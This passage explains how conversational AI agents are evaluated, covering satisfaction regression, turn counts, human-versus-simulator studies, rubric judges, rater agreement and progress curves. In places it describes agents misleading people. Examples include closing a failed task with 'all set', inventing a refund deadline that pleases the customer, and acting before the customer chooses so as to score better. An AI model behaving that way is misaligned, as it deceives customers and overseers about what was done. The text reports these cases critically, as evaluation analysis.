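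A company can't tell from a list of counts and ratings which ones matter to its customers. Researchers who built telephone systems worked on this problem long before large language models existed.

### Predicting satisfaction from success and cost

In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed using customers' ratings to decide how much each measure should count. They started from two automated agents that give train timetables. A caller wants to travel from Torino to Milano, and both agents mishear the departure city. Agent A checks each detail with a yes-or-no question and needs 23 utterances, ten of them to repair the mistake. Agent B carries on, lets the caller correct it in passing, and needs only ten utterances in total. Earlier researchers had found that agent A's method succeeded more often and agent B's was about twice as fast, but they couldn't tell which advantage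 mattered more.

Walker and colleagues measure success by the details that the caller and the agent have to exchange, such as the two cities and the departure time:

$$\kappa=\frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)}$$

$P(A)$ is the share of details that came out right, and $P(E)$ is the share expected by chance. In the paper's made-up data, agent A got 79.5% right and agent B 59%, with 7.9% expected by chance, so κ is 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B. Because κ corrects for chance, it can be used to compare a task with two possible answers to one with fifty.

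Performance is then success minus costs:

$$\text{Performance}=\alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances, the elapsed time or the number of repairs. The function $\mathcal{N}$ rescales every measure to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that seconds and utterances can be added together. The evaluator finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ by having users rate their satisfaction after real conversations and fitting a linear regression that predicts those ratings from the measures.

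The method assumes that reported satisfaction is the right thing to predict, and that success and dialogue costs such as length contribute to it independently. The second assumption can give odd results. Suppose the regression gives success a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 0.3. A conversation one standard deviation below average on success but two standard deviations shorter than average scores −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, slightly better than an average conversation. A customer whose refund went wrong would be unlikely to rate it that highly. Walker and colleagues recognised that later data might require interaction terms, which let the value of brevity depend on whether the task succeeded.

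Practical difficulties include the choice of measures for the regression and the effect of rescaling on the accuracy of its predictions (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, 2006). The weights also come from particular users of a particular system, so a shop can't assume that weights fitted to callers asking about trains will suit its own customers.

### What a program can count

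To count words in Mei's conversation, suppose the agent's message in turn 4 reads: "Returning the bottle would refund 54.04, and exchanging the bed and the chair would save 41.64. The refund goes to your card within three days."

| Count | Definition | Mei's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Messages the customer writes before the request is settled | 3 |
| Agent words per message | Length of the text the customer has to read | 25 in turn 4 |
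| Repeated questions | Questions the customer has already answered | 0 |
| Avoidable questions | Questions the agent could answer from a record it may read | 0 |
| Repairs | Customer messages that correct the agent | 0 |

A count of three messages is only meaningful when compared with the number the task requires. Under the reworded confirmation rule, Mei also has to approve the details, which would bring her total to four. The agent could have saved her a message by giving both amounts when it first explained the choice, so that she didn't have to ask. She would then write three messages, with her request, her decision and her "yes". Comparing the conversation with the best possible one shows this saving, whereas comparing lengths with and without confirmation would only show that confirmation adds a message.

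A low turn count can also mean that the agent gave up. *PIPA* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, all since superseded, on τ-bench. On the retail tasks, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 6.7 turns and completed 15% of the tasks, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 17.1 turns and completed 38%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 7.7 turns and completed 62%. Ranking by length alone would put Gemini ahead of Claude. It is safer to compare lengths only among successful conversations and to report how many there were.

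Question counts can also be inaccurate, because programs often count every message to the user as a question. An agent that sends many messages may be asking too much, or it may just be delivering its answer in pieces. Someone has to label which messages are questions, at least in a sample, before the count can be interpreted.

### What people thought of the same agent

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, first posted March 2026, later revised) is the largest τ-bench study so far to compare such measures with the opinions of people who have talked to the agent. It replaced the simulated user with 451 people. Three different people did each of the 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent, built on GPT-5.2, which gives 495 conversations.

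The participants were crowd workers living in the United States. Each one read a customer's instruction, played that customer in a chat window, and ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished. Then they filled in a survey. For success they chose among five answers: not completed because of a policy that the agent explained clearly, failed, partly completed, completed, or completed beyond expectations. They also rated six qualities:

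| Quality | Options |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 4, from "very inefficient" to "very efficient" |
| Number of clarifying questions | Too few, about right, too many |
| Effort of answering them | Low, medium, high |
| Human-likeness | No, partially, yes |
| Smoothness of the interaction | 4, from "not smooth" to "excellent" |
| Willingness to use the agent again | 5, from "absolutely no" to "absolutely yes" |

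The last rating was an overall mark from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues count these six, success and the overall mark as their eight quality dimensions.

They call τ-bench's success flag "largely orthogonal" to people's ratings. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a flag of 0 successful. Among those with a flag of 1, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, so at most 67% counted as successes. People were therefore about as likely to call a conversation successful whether the flag was 0 or 1. The two groups' ratings also looked almost the same on all eight dimensions.

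There was some association between the flag and people's verdicts (yes, no or blocked by policy), with a Cramér's V of 0.168 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Refusals may explain much of it. Of the conversations that people described as blocked by policy, 81% had a flag of 1, compared with the agent's overall success rate of 63.6% with people. An honest refusal also counts as "no" on the survey, so some of the 33% may be correct refusals rather than real disagreements between the flag and the person's verdict.

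Walker's regression would probably give the flag a weight near zero on these ratings, even if customers care whether their refund arrives, because people rated what they could see. The interface showed some of the agent's tool activity, but few participants would have checked an argument in a tool call against their instruction, and an agent that closes a failed task with "all set" can fool a person as easily as a judge. The flag could also be wrong, either because of the known faults in τ-bench's tasks or because the agent did exactly what a participant asked, but the request differed slightly from the instruction. The 70.6% includes deceived customers, incorrect flags and harmless deviations, and the study doesn't separate them.

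The participants were also paid to role-play the tasks, so a refund to the wrong card cost them nothing. A real customer in Mei's position would care more about the money and perhaps less about whether the agent seemed human. Outcomes could therefore matter more in a live shop than in this survey.

A data-cleaning step could also have affected the ratings. GPT-5 graded every session, partly on whether the survey answers reflected the conversation, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the sessions that passed. One author graded 51 sessions by hand and accepted six of the 15 that GPT-5 rejected. The filter may therefore have removed some sincere ratings because GPT-5 judged that they didn't match the conversation.

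### How simulated users behaved and rated

Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with 31 language models in the customer's role. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% included a polite phrase, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. In one retail task, a participant returning an air purifier identified himself with just "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave details only when the agent asked, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three.

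Most general-purpose simulators made the task easier for the agent, which succeeded with them up to 77.8% of the time. Message counts from simulated conversations therefore tend to understate how much work the agent creates for real customers.

The simulators' ratings were also too high. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did on a three-level scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-level scale. Its scores for success were slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 points. A developer who used GPT-5.1's ratings in place of a survey could therefore miss problems with the agent's manner.

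To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues compute the User-Sim Index. It starts with countable features of the customer's messages, such as the share that are short. If $M$ is the simulator's value for a feature and $H$ the human value, the similarity is

$$\text{Dice}=100\cdot\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For short messages, GPT-4o's 1% against 29% gives 6.7 out of 100, and for polite ones, 49% against 15.3% gives 47.6. Averaging the features within each group gives four scores: $D_1$ for style, $D_2$ for how much information comes at once, $D_3$ for clarification and $D_4$ for reactions to errors. The index combines them with two further comparisons:

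$$\text{USI}=\tfrac16\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+100(1-\text{MAE})\big)$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. The gap is calculated separately for five bands of task difficulty, then averaged, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average absolute difference between the simulator's survey ratings and people's, as a share of the rating scale.

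The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and bigger or newer models were not reliably better. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini more human by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

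The gap to people is probably real, but I wouldn't read much into its exact size.

The Dice formula gives low similarity scores for small differences in rare behaviours. In the 50-task test, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a similarity of 0. On survey ratings, people scored 97.4 against each other and the simulators scored between 62 and 78. A score of 97.4 would be surprising for individual ratings, since two people who choose neighbouring levels on a three-level question differ by half the scale. The score may reflect agreement between group averages, which would make the simulators look worse by comparison than they are.

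### Same completion rate, different preferences

Kim and colleagues had people choose between two conversations instead of rating them. Their framework, since renamed *AURA*, scores an agent on five measures: whether its intermediate steps fit the request, how many of its tool calls failed, whether the information it presents is what the user needs, whether it follows the policy, and whether it completes the task.

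Sixteen graduate-level participants each read six pairs of τ-bench conversations. For each pair, they picked the conversation they found more satisfactory from the user's point of view or stated no preference.

| Comparison | Task completion | Average of the five measures | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini against Mistral Large, airline | 0.26 and 0.26 | 0.64 and 0.56 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash against Llama 3.3 70B, retail | 0.15 and 0.36 | 0.64 and 0.64 | Llama 3.3 70B |

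Both preferences were statistically significant (p < 0.05) once Kim and colleagues excluded "no preference" answers. So people noticed differences between agents with the same completion rate, but completion still mattered to them.

The comparison is less controlled than it appears in the table. The agents had equal completion rates over the whole benchmark, but Kim and colleagues drew the pairs at random, so one conversation in a pair could have succeeded and the other failed. The average also includes task completion, so Gemini, with a much lower completion rate, could match Llama's average only by scoring higher on the other four measures combined. Most of that lead came from its intermediate steps, which a customer never sees. The retail result therefore doesn't show that people value completion more than good manners.

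When participants explained their choices, they most often mentioned conciseness and task completion, followed by coherence and naturalness. One of the sample reasons in their instructions was that an agent "provides unnecessary information", which may have led them to mention conciseness more often. They were also reading other people's conversations, and a reader may like a brisk exchange that would have left the customer with questions.

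### Five aspects and their weights

Surveys are slow, so most developers give the job to an LLM judge with a rubric. A recent example comes from Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, published in November. Their benchmark has 2,620 problems. Each begins with a vague request, such as when "a big game" takes place, and continues with two follow-up requests from a simulated user. For every conversation, the judge scores five aspects in separate calls, each at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1:

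| Aspect | What the judge looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Accurate use of what the tools returned | 0.30 |
| Consistency | No contradictions between the agent's statements | 0.20 |
| Relevance | Tool calls that fit the request | 0.20 |
| Efficiency | No redundant calls | 0.20 |
| Adaptability | Sensible reactions to errors and unclear requests | 0.10 |

Another judge decides whether the agent fully resolved each of the three requests. The two kinds of score can diverge widely, as they do for five of the nine models.

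| Model | Rubric | Requests resolved | All three resolved | Tool calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 56.3% | 26.0% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.759 | 67.5% | 36.4% | 10.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 67.9% | 37.7% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 57.0% | 25.1% | 15.6 |

Across the nine models, the rank correlation between rubric scores and the share of requests resolved was only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini scored highest on the rubric but resolved the second-fewest requests.

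Gholami and colleagues warn against interpreting small differences in the second decimal place. Each level is worth 0.25, so a difference of 0.01 on one aspect corresponds to a one-level change in about 4% of conversations. GPT-5.4-mini's lead of 0.817 to 0.809 is no reason to prefer it. Running more conversations would reduce the sampling error but not the uncertainty in how the judge separates "minor" from "noticeable".

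A failed conversation can score higher on the rubric than a successful one. In one problem, a user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the phone database returned a list of brands that broke off before Samsung. GPT-5.4-mini reported that it couldn't find the phone and offered to try again. It failed all three requests but scored 0.925 on the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 explained that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge, which satisfied the success judge on all three requests. It scored 0.60, losing points for relevance, efficiency and correctness.

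The scoring rules favour caution even more than this case suggests. The judge's instructions give an agent that calls no tools full marks for efficiency, even if it should have called some. It also gets full marks for consistency if it has no tool results to repeat, and for correctness if its answer doesn't rely on tools. It would score 0 for relevance, but its total would still be 0.70 before any credit for adaptability, which is higher than the scores of four of the nine models.

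Gholami and colleagues call this a dialogue-quality rubric, but its detailed instructions are almost entirely about tool use. None of the five aspects covers tone, length or the effort a customer has to make. Mei's agent would get 0.75 for efficiency because of the repeated read and probably 1 for everything else, for a total of 0.95. Even the invented deadline might not lower the score, because the judge has to base every correctness error on a mismatch with a tool result, and no tool result mentions a deadline.

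### When raters disagree

Two people can read the same conversation and rate it differently. In Zhou's study, the three people who did a task each had their own conversation with the agent, so a difference between their ratings could come from the rater or from the conversation. Measuring disagreement between raters requires several people to rate the same transcripts.

For ordered levels, the usual measure is the quadratic weighted κ:

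$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of conversations that one rater puts at level $i$ and the other at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each level. A disagreement of one level counts 1, two levels 4 and three levels 9. Gholami and colleagues found a weighted κ of 0.53 between human raters and their judge on the five aspects. The ordinary κ was 0.68 on whether the agent had resolved the request. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit the common experience that people agree more easily on outcomes than on manner.

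Tone is especially hard to score because language models are rarely rude, so most ratings are at the top of the scale. Suppose two raters score the tone of 100 conversations. Each gives 95 of them a 5 and the other five a 4, but they pick different conversations for the 4s. They agree on 90 conversations, but we would expect them to agree on 90.5 by chance, so κ is about −0.05. The average tone score would be 4.95 for almost any agent, and which conversations scored lower would depend on the rater.

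For judging tone, a list of specific faults works better than a scale. A rater can check whether the agent blamed the customer, ignored distress she expressed, or apologised so often that the answer was hard to find. Kim's method of showing two conversations side by side also helps, because raters can prefer one of two polite replies even when they would give both a 5.

The outcome can also affect how people rate everything else. Someone who received a refund may remember the agent's questions as reasonable, while someone who was refused may find the same questions annoying. The survey in Zhou's study asked about success first, which may have strengthened this effect. Ratings hardly differed between flags of 0 and 1, but that doesn't rule this out, because people never saw the flag and would be influenced by the outcome they believed in. An evaluator can reduce the effect by having one group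 of raters judge the agent's manner from a transcript cut before the outcome becomes clear, and another group judge the result.

### Fewer questions or fewer wrong guesses

Some good qualities conflict, so an agent can't get full marks for all of them. Agent A's callers reached the right train more often because the agent asked more questions. On the vague request about a big game in ToolTurns, GPT-4o-mini asked nothing, guessed that the user meant basketball, and announced a playoff game, but the user had an unrelated October game in mind. Gemma 4 searched the web, then asked which sport the user meant, and later resolved all three requests. A measure that only rewards asking fewer questions would have scored GPT-4o-mini's opening higher.

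Zhou's survey sensibly puts the best answer in the middle, with options for asking too few questions, about the right number, or too many. But if an evaluator codes these options as 1, 2 and 3 and averages them, an agent that asks too few questions half the time and too many the other half gets a perfect 2. Evaluators should keep the shares of "too few" and "too many" separate.

For a shop, it also helps to weigh the time a question takes the user against the harm of the mistake it prevents. Asking Mei which colour she prefers before a lookup wastes her time, since the agent could show her both, but asking which card should receive the refund is worth a message because she can't easily undo the return.

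### Giving every level an example

Much disagreement between raters comes from words like "minor" and "noticeable", which the ToolTurns rubric uses to describe its levels. An example at each level gives raters something to compare a conversation with. Two scales for Mei's task might look like the ones below. The second is for a case where she has asked for the refund on her gift card and the agent has named her credit card by mistake.

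| Level | Clarity of the choice | Handling of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Your order is eligible for one post-delivery modification." Mei can't tell what she may choose | The agent names the credit card again, as if she had written nothing |
| 2 | The agent explains the choice but lists old and new prices, so she has to do the sums | The agent switches to the gift card only after she repeats herself |
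| 3 | She learns both amounts, but only after asking for them | The agent switches at once but doesn't restate the return |
| 4 | One message gives both options with their amounts and asks which she wants | The agent restates the return with the gift card and asks for a yes |

Raters should try the examples on a few dozen conversations before the real scoring. If they often hesitate between levels 2 and 3, the examples for those levels are too similar or describe two different faults. The scale also needs a "not applicable" option. ToolTurns gives an agent full marks for adaptability when nothing went wrong, which raises the average of any agent that happens to get easy conversations.

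With these scales and a list of faults for the rest, Mei's conversation scores as follows.

| Quality | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | No fault | Every message concerns the return, the exchange or the refund |
| Clarity | 3 of 4 | Mei had to ask for the amounts |
| Tone | No fault | The replies are short and neutral, like her own messages |
| Handling of corrections | Not applicable | She had nothing to correct |
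| Stated preferences | No fault | The agent returned the item she chose |

Raters who score the agent's tone should see only what the agent saw. Mei's hidden instruction describes her as sad and in debt, but she never mentions either, so even a rater who has read the instruction shouldn't mark the agent down for a lack of sympathy.

None of these scores reflects the invented deadline, which might even raise Mei's survey rating. "Within three days" is concrete and reassuring, so she would probably leave the chat more satisfied than if the agent had admitted that it didn't know. Her opinion would change on the fourth day, when the money still hadn't arrived, but she would have filled in the survey long before then. A shop that relies on satisfaction ratings should therefore survey some customers again after the refund was due, and check the agent's claims against the policy in the meantime.

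## Scoring progress turn by turn

A success flag and a satisfaction survey both describe a conversation as a whole, so a developer can't tell from either one how far a failed agent got, how quickly a successful one finished, or which turn decided the outcome. Finding out requires scoring the conversation at several points.

### Counting subgoals

The usual way to give partial credit is to divide a task into subgoals and count how many the agent has reached. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, did this for household tasks, games, websites and office tools. Let $g_1,\dots,g_K$ be the subgoals and $s_i$ the state after step $i$, and let $f(s_i,g_k)$ be 1 if that state shows that the agent has reached subgoal $g_k$ and 0 otherwise. The progress rate after step $t$ is

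$$r_t=\max_{0\le i\le t}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i,g_k)$$

In one household task, the agent has to put a clean egg in the microwave. The four subgoals are opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it and putting it in the microwave. An agent that stops with the clean egg in its hand has a progress rate of 0.75 and a success flag of 0. For tasks like filling in a spreadsheet, a program can compare the half-finished result with the finished one, so $f$ is the similarity between them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

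The progress rate is most useful when nearly every attempt fails. Two small models, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, completed only 2.1% and 3.9% of the tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. The progress rate can also reveal a fault that is easy to fix. CodeLlama-34b made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but succeeded less often (7.6% against 10.0%), partly because it often omitted the "finish" action at the end of tool tasks.

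To check the measure, four of the study's authors rated the progress of 60 trajectories for each of eight task types without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their ratings and those scores was above 0.95 for every type. Raters who hadn't helped design the measure might have agreed with it less.

The progress rate never falls because the formula takes a maximum, so an agent that books the right flight and then cancels it by mistake keeps its full score. It also weights every subgoal equally, even though opening a fridge takes less than a quarter of the work and explaining a shop's rule matters less than refunding the right card. The progress rate therefore works better as a supplement to the final-state check than as a replacement.

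### The area under the progress curve

Ma and colleagues matched most subgoals with text patterns, which suits a game with fixed wording but not a free-form conversation. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) presents TED, a framework in which each subgoal is a plain-language grading note, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". An LLM judge reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent fulfilled each note, repeating this several times, and the majority verdict counts. Anyone who knows the task can write such notes, and the evaluator doesn't need access to the database. However, the judge can't notice a change that failed silently.

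For Mei's task, there could be four notes:

1. The agent explains that she can have either one return or one exchange.
2. The agent tells her that the return would refund 54.04.
3. The agent tells her that the exchange would save 41.64.
4. The agent returns the bottle to her credit card.

The conversation has three exchanges, each made up of a message from Mei and everything the agent does in reply. The agent fulfils the first note in the first exchange, the next two in the second and the last in the third, so its progress after each exchange is 0.25, 0.75 and 1.

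Chong and colleagues measure speed in two ways. Let $p(t)$ be the progress after exchange $t$, with $p(0)=0$. Progress per turn divides the final progress by the number of exchanges $T$ the agent needed to reach it:

$$\text{PPT}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(p(t+1)-p(t)\big)=\frac{p(T)}{T}$$

All the intermediate values cancel, so it makes no difference when the agent made its progress. The area under the curve does depend on that. It joins the values with straight lines and measures the area below them, where $T$ is now the maximum length of a conversation:

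$$\text{AUC}=\int_0^T p(t)\,dt$$

Take two agents that both finish a task in three exchanges.

| | Progress | Progress per turn | Area up to exchange 3 | Scaled area, limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1/3 | 1.75 | 0.964 |
| Second agent | 0.25, 0.25, 1 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.920 |

The last column needs some explanation. The published areas lie between 0 and 1, so Chong and colleagues must have scaled them, but neither their formula nor their appendix on the metrics gives the scaling. Their examples fit a simple rule that measures the area from the first exchange, holds the final progress constant until the limit of 15 exchanges, and divides the area by 14. Under this rule, an agent that finishes in the first exchange gets 1, and one that is halfway after the first exchange and finishes in the second gets 0.982, as reported.

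This scaling makes differences look small. The second agent had done half as much as the first after one exchange and a third as much after two, but its score is only 0.045 lower because both agents get full marks for the 12 unused exchanges. With a limit of eight, which Chong and colleagues used for their ToolSandbox tasks, the same two agents would be 0.089 apart. Areas from tests with different limits are therefore not comparable.

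### Experts, novices and the best of 20 attempts

Chong and colleagues used these measures to find out how much the customer's expertise matters. They had gpt-4.1 play either an expert customer, who knows the system and gives complete, precise information, or a non-expert, who is vague, leaves out important details and answers only what the agent asks. Each agent tried 21 airline tasks from τ²-bench 20 times with each kind of customer. All the models are now outdated.

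| Measure | Customer | GPT-5 | gpt-4.1 | Mistral Large | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress | Expert | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Average progress | Non-expert | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Best progress | Expert | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Best progress | Non-expert | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Best area | Expert | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Best area | Non-expert | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
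| Best progress per turn | Expert | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Best progress per turn | Non-expert | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

For most agents, the best progress was about the same with either customer, but the area was much smaller with the non-expert. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent can't book a flight before it knows the date, and even a perfect agent would progress more slowly with a customer who withholds it. The area depends on the customer as well as the agent, so it is fairest for comparing agents that serve the same kind of customer.

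Experts can be harder for an agent to serve than non-experts. Some experts gave all their information in the first message, and the agent then got confused and made things up. It handled the non-expert's gradual answers more easily. This may be why GPT-5 and gpt-4.1 have slightly higher best progress with the non-expert.

For the "best" values in the table, Chong and colleagues take the highest value from 20 attempts at each task and then average over tasks. Mistral Large has a higher best area with the expert than gpt-4.1 (0.87 against 0.85), but its average progress is lower (0.54 against 0.75). The average is the better guide to what a customer can expect. On the same tasks, τ²-bench's own scoring gave a pass^4 of 0.29 for gpt-4.1 and 0.07 for Mistral Large. An easy fix would be to average the area over all attempts, preferably reporting the spread as well.

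Progress per turn has a different weakness, because it doesn't count turns after the agent's last progress. Mistral Nemo ties with gpt-4.1 at 0.25 with the non-expert, although it reached only 71% of the subgoals in its best attempts, compared with 96% for gpt-4.1. For example, the published scores for one airline task imply that Mistral Nemo reached half the subgoals in two exchanges and then got no further, while gpt-4o-mini reached all of them in eight. Mistral Nemo's progress per turn is 0.25 and gpt-4o-mini's is 0.125, even though only gpt-4o-mini finished the task. As with conversation length, it is safer to compare this measure only among agents that finished.

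### Why acting first scores well

Early progress is usually good, but an agent can also achieve it by acting before asking for clarification. Chong and colleagues describe a task about finding a reminder, where Mistral Nemo called tools in the first exchange and asked for clarification afterwards, while GPT-5 asked first. Both ended with a progress per turn of 0.20, but Mistral Nemo's area was 0.88 and GPT-5's was 0.61. A premature return would raise the area in the same way.

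Here are three ways to handle Mei's request, scored with the four notes above.

| What the agent does | Progress | Progress per turn | Scaled area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle at once and explains that an exchange is no longer possible, then gives both amounts when she asks | 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 0.982 |
| Handles the conversation as Mei's agent did | 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0.33 | 0.955 |
| Does the same, but lists the details and waits for her yes before the return | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0.938 |

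Both measures rank the agents in the reverse of the correct order. The first agent gets the highest score on both, even though it returns the bottle before Mei has heard either amount. The third agent follows the confirmation rule and ranks last.

Notes that specify an order would correct this. Chong and colleagues allow such notes, using words like "before" and "after". The fourth note could require the agent to return the bottle only after Mei has heard both amounts and accepted the details. The hasty agent would then never fulfil it, and its progress would stop at 0.75. The careful agent would still get a slightly smaller area than one that needed no confirmation, so it is best to compare each agent with the fastest conversation the policy allows.

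### Where the first error falls

A test can also mark each turn as right or wrong without defining subgoals. *MTU-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is built from existing dialogue datasets and checks the agent's tool use in every turn against a recorded answer. It summarises the results of a conversation in three ways.

Average turn success is the share of turns the agent got right. The softened version also reduces the score of correct turns that follow an error. If the last error was in turn $i$, a correct turn $j$ after it scores

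$$1-e^{-(j-i)}$$

which is 0.63 for the next turn, 0.86 for the one after and nearly 1 from the fifth turn onwards. The third measure, called task process rate, is the position of the first error as a share of the conversation. The main text of the paper divides the number of the first wrong turn by the number of turns, while the worked example in the appendix subtracts one first. The appendix version makes more sense. With the other, an agent whose only error comes in the last turn would get a 1, the same as an agent that made no errors.

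Suppose an agent makes one error in five turns.

| Wrong turn | Average turn success | Softened version | Position of first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

Average turn success is the same in all three cases. The softened version barely distinguishes an error in the first turn from one in the third. It can also give scores that are too high when there are several errors. If the agent is wrong in turns 1 and 5, the formula taken literally gives turns 2 to 4 full marks, because they come before the last error.

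In conversations that needed at most one tool at a time, GPT-4 got 73.7% of turns right in 2024 but completed only 29.6% of conversations without an error. Its average first-error position was 45.4%. The softened score, 67.4%, was close to the plain average.

Wang and colleagues asked people to compare two models' answers on 50 conversations, and the people's preferences correlated well with the softened score (0.83). But the formula is only a rough guess at how long an error does harm. A wrong delivery address in turn 2 can matter more in turn 9 than in turn 3, while a wrong song may be forgotten at once. Wang and colleagues also scored each turn's tool use independently, so their study can't show what an agent would have done after its own mistake.

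### Right answers from a correct history

Many tests give the model the gold history before each turn, which is the correct conversation up to that point, and score only its next message or tool call. This keeps the agent's earlier mistakes out of later turns. In a closed-loop run, the agent has to continue from its own earlier turns. Tests with gold history are cheaper and easier to reproduce, so a developer might hope that an improvement on them will carry over to closed-loop runs.

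*When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Dialpad, which sells business phone and contact-centre software. The study started with 130 customer-support workflows, each with a policy, a set of tools and one or more customer goals. Two copies of GPT-5 played the customer and the agent in 1,800 conversations. Two other models then checked each conversation for logic, missing steps and compliance with the policy, and 1,027 passed both models' checks.

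Laskar and colleagues used most of these conversations to fine-tune four small models, meaning that they trained the models further on examples of the correct next step. They kept 84 conversations for testing. These contain 542 agent decisions, of which 376 are messages and 166 are tool calls. Every model went through five tests, before and after fine-tuning:

- Text similarity: how many words the model's message shares with the recorded one, given the gold history.
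- Turn success: whether an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepts the next message or tool call, again given the gold history.
- Strict tool check: whether the function name and all arguments match the recorded call exactly.
- Closed-loop replay: whether the model gets through the whole conversation on its own earlier output without leaving a failed tool call unresolved. It has two retries after a wrong call.
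- Holistic judgment: whether the same judge finds that the replay fully met the customer's goal, with no policy violation and no tool error.

The table gives each result before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns cover the 77 test conversations that require tools.

| Model | Message turns accepted | Tool turns accepted | Exact tool calls | Completed in closed loop | Passed by the holistic judge |
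|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32.4% → 61.4% | 21.7% → 26.5% | 3.6% → 13.9% | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.8% → 64.4% | 26.5% → 32.5% | 5.4% → 18.1% | 0 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.7% → 50.8% | 9.6% → 19.3% | 3.0% → 0.0% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.8% → 56.9% | 13.3% → 16.3% | 1.8% → 1.8% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

After fine-tuning, average success on message turns rose from 33.2% to 58.4%, and average text similarity rose from 24.8 to 49.2 out of 100. These averages alone would overstate how well fine-tuning worked, because the best model completed only eight of the 77 tool workflows on its own, and the holistic judge passed none.

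Some of the gap comes from averaging. Messages make up 69% of the decisions, so they dominate the overall turn score, which rose from 28.5% to 47.7%. The score on tool turns rose by only 5.9 points on average, and Gemma 3 4B no longer made the few exact calls it had made before.

Laskar and colleagues attribute the rest to the fact that gold history puts the conversation back into the correct state before every decision, so the model never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes. In Mei's case, a model tested on the final turn would see both amounts and her choice already in the conversation, and would only have to issue the return. In a closed-loop run, the same model might have forgotten to look up the chair two turns earlier, and would now have to notice and fix that. The gold history also contains earlier tool calls in the right format, which the model can imitate. CONFETTI, an earlier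 benchmark paper, had warned that this could inflate scores on later turns.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show how much of the failure comes from one error causing the next. A workflow fails if any of its tool calls stays wrong, and the 77 workflows contain about 2.2 recorded calls each. The best model made 18.1% of calls exactly right when given a perfect history. If each call succeeded independently at that rate, the model would complete only about two of the 77 workflows on the first try. With retries, it completed eight. Low accuracy on single calls is therefore enough to predict nearly total failure. To measure the additional effect of earlier mistakes, one could count the conversations in which a model gets every call right with a perfect history, then compare that count with the count from a closed-loop run that uses the same matching rule and no retries.

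The closed-loop test is also stricter than real life because it accepts only the recorded tool call. Some of the calls it rejected were probably fine, since the judge accepted far more of the models' tool turns than the exact check did. For Gemma 3 4B after fine-tuning, the judge accepted 19.3% of tool turns, while none matched the recorded call exactly.

The customer's messages in the closed-loop test are fixed too. If a model sensibly asks Mei which card she wants the refund on, the reply might be "then return the bottle", because that is the next line in the recording, and the model can fail as a result. These problems also affect the holistic result, because under the judge's criteria no replay with a tool error can pass. At most 11 replays across the four fine-tuned models could have passed, so the column of zeros is less striking.

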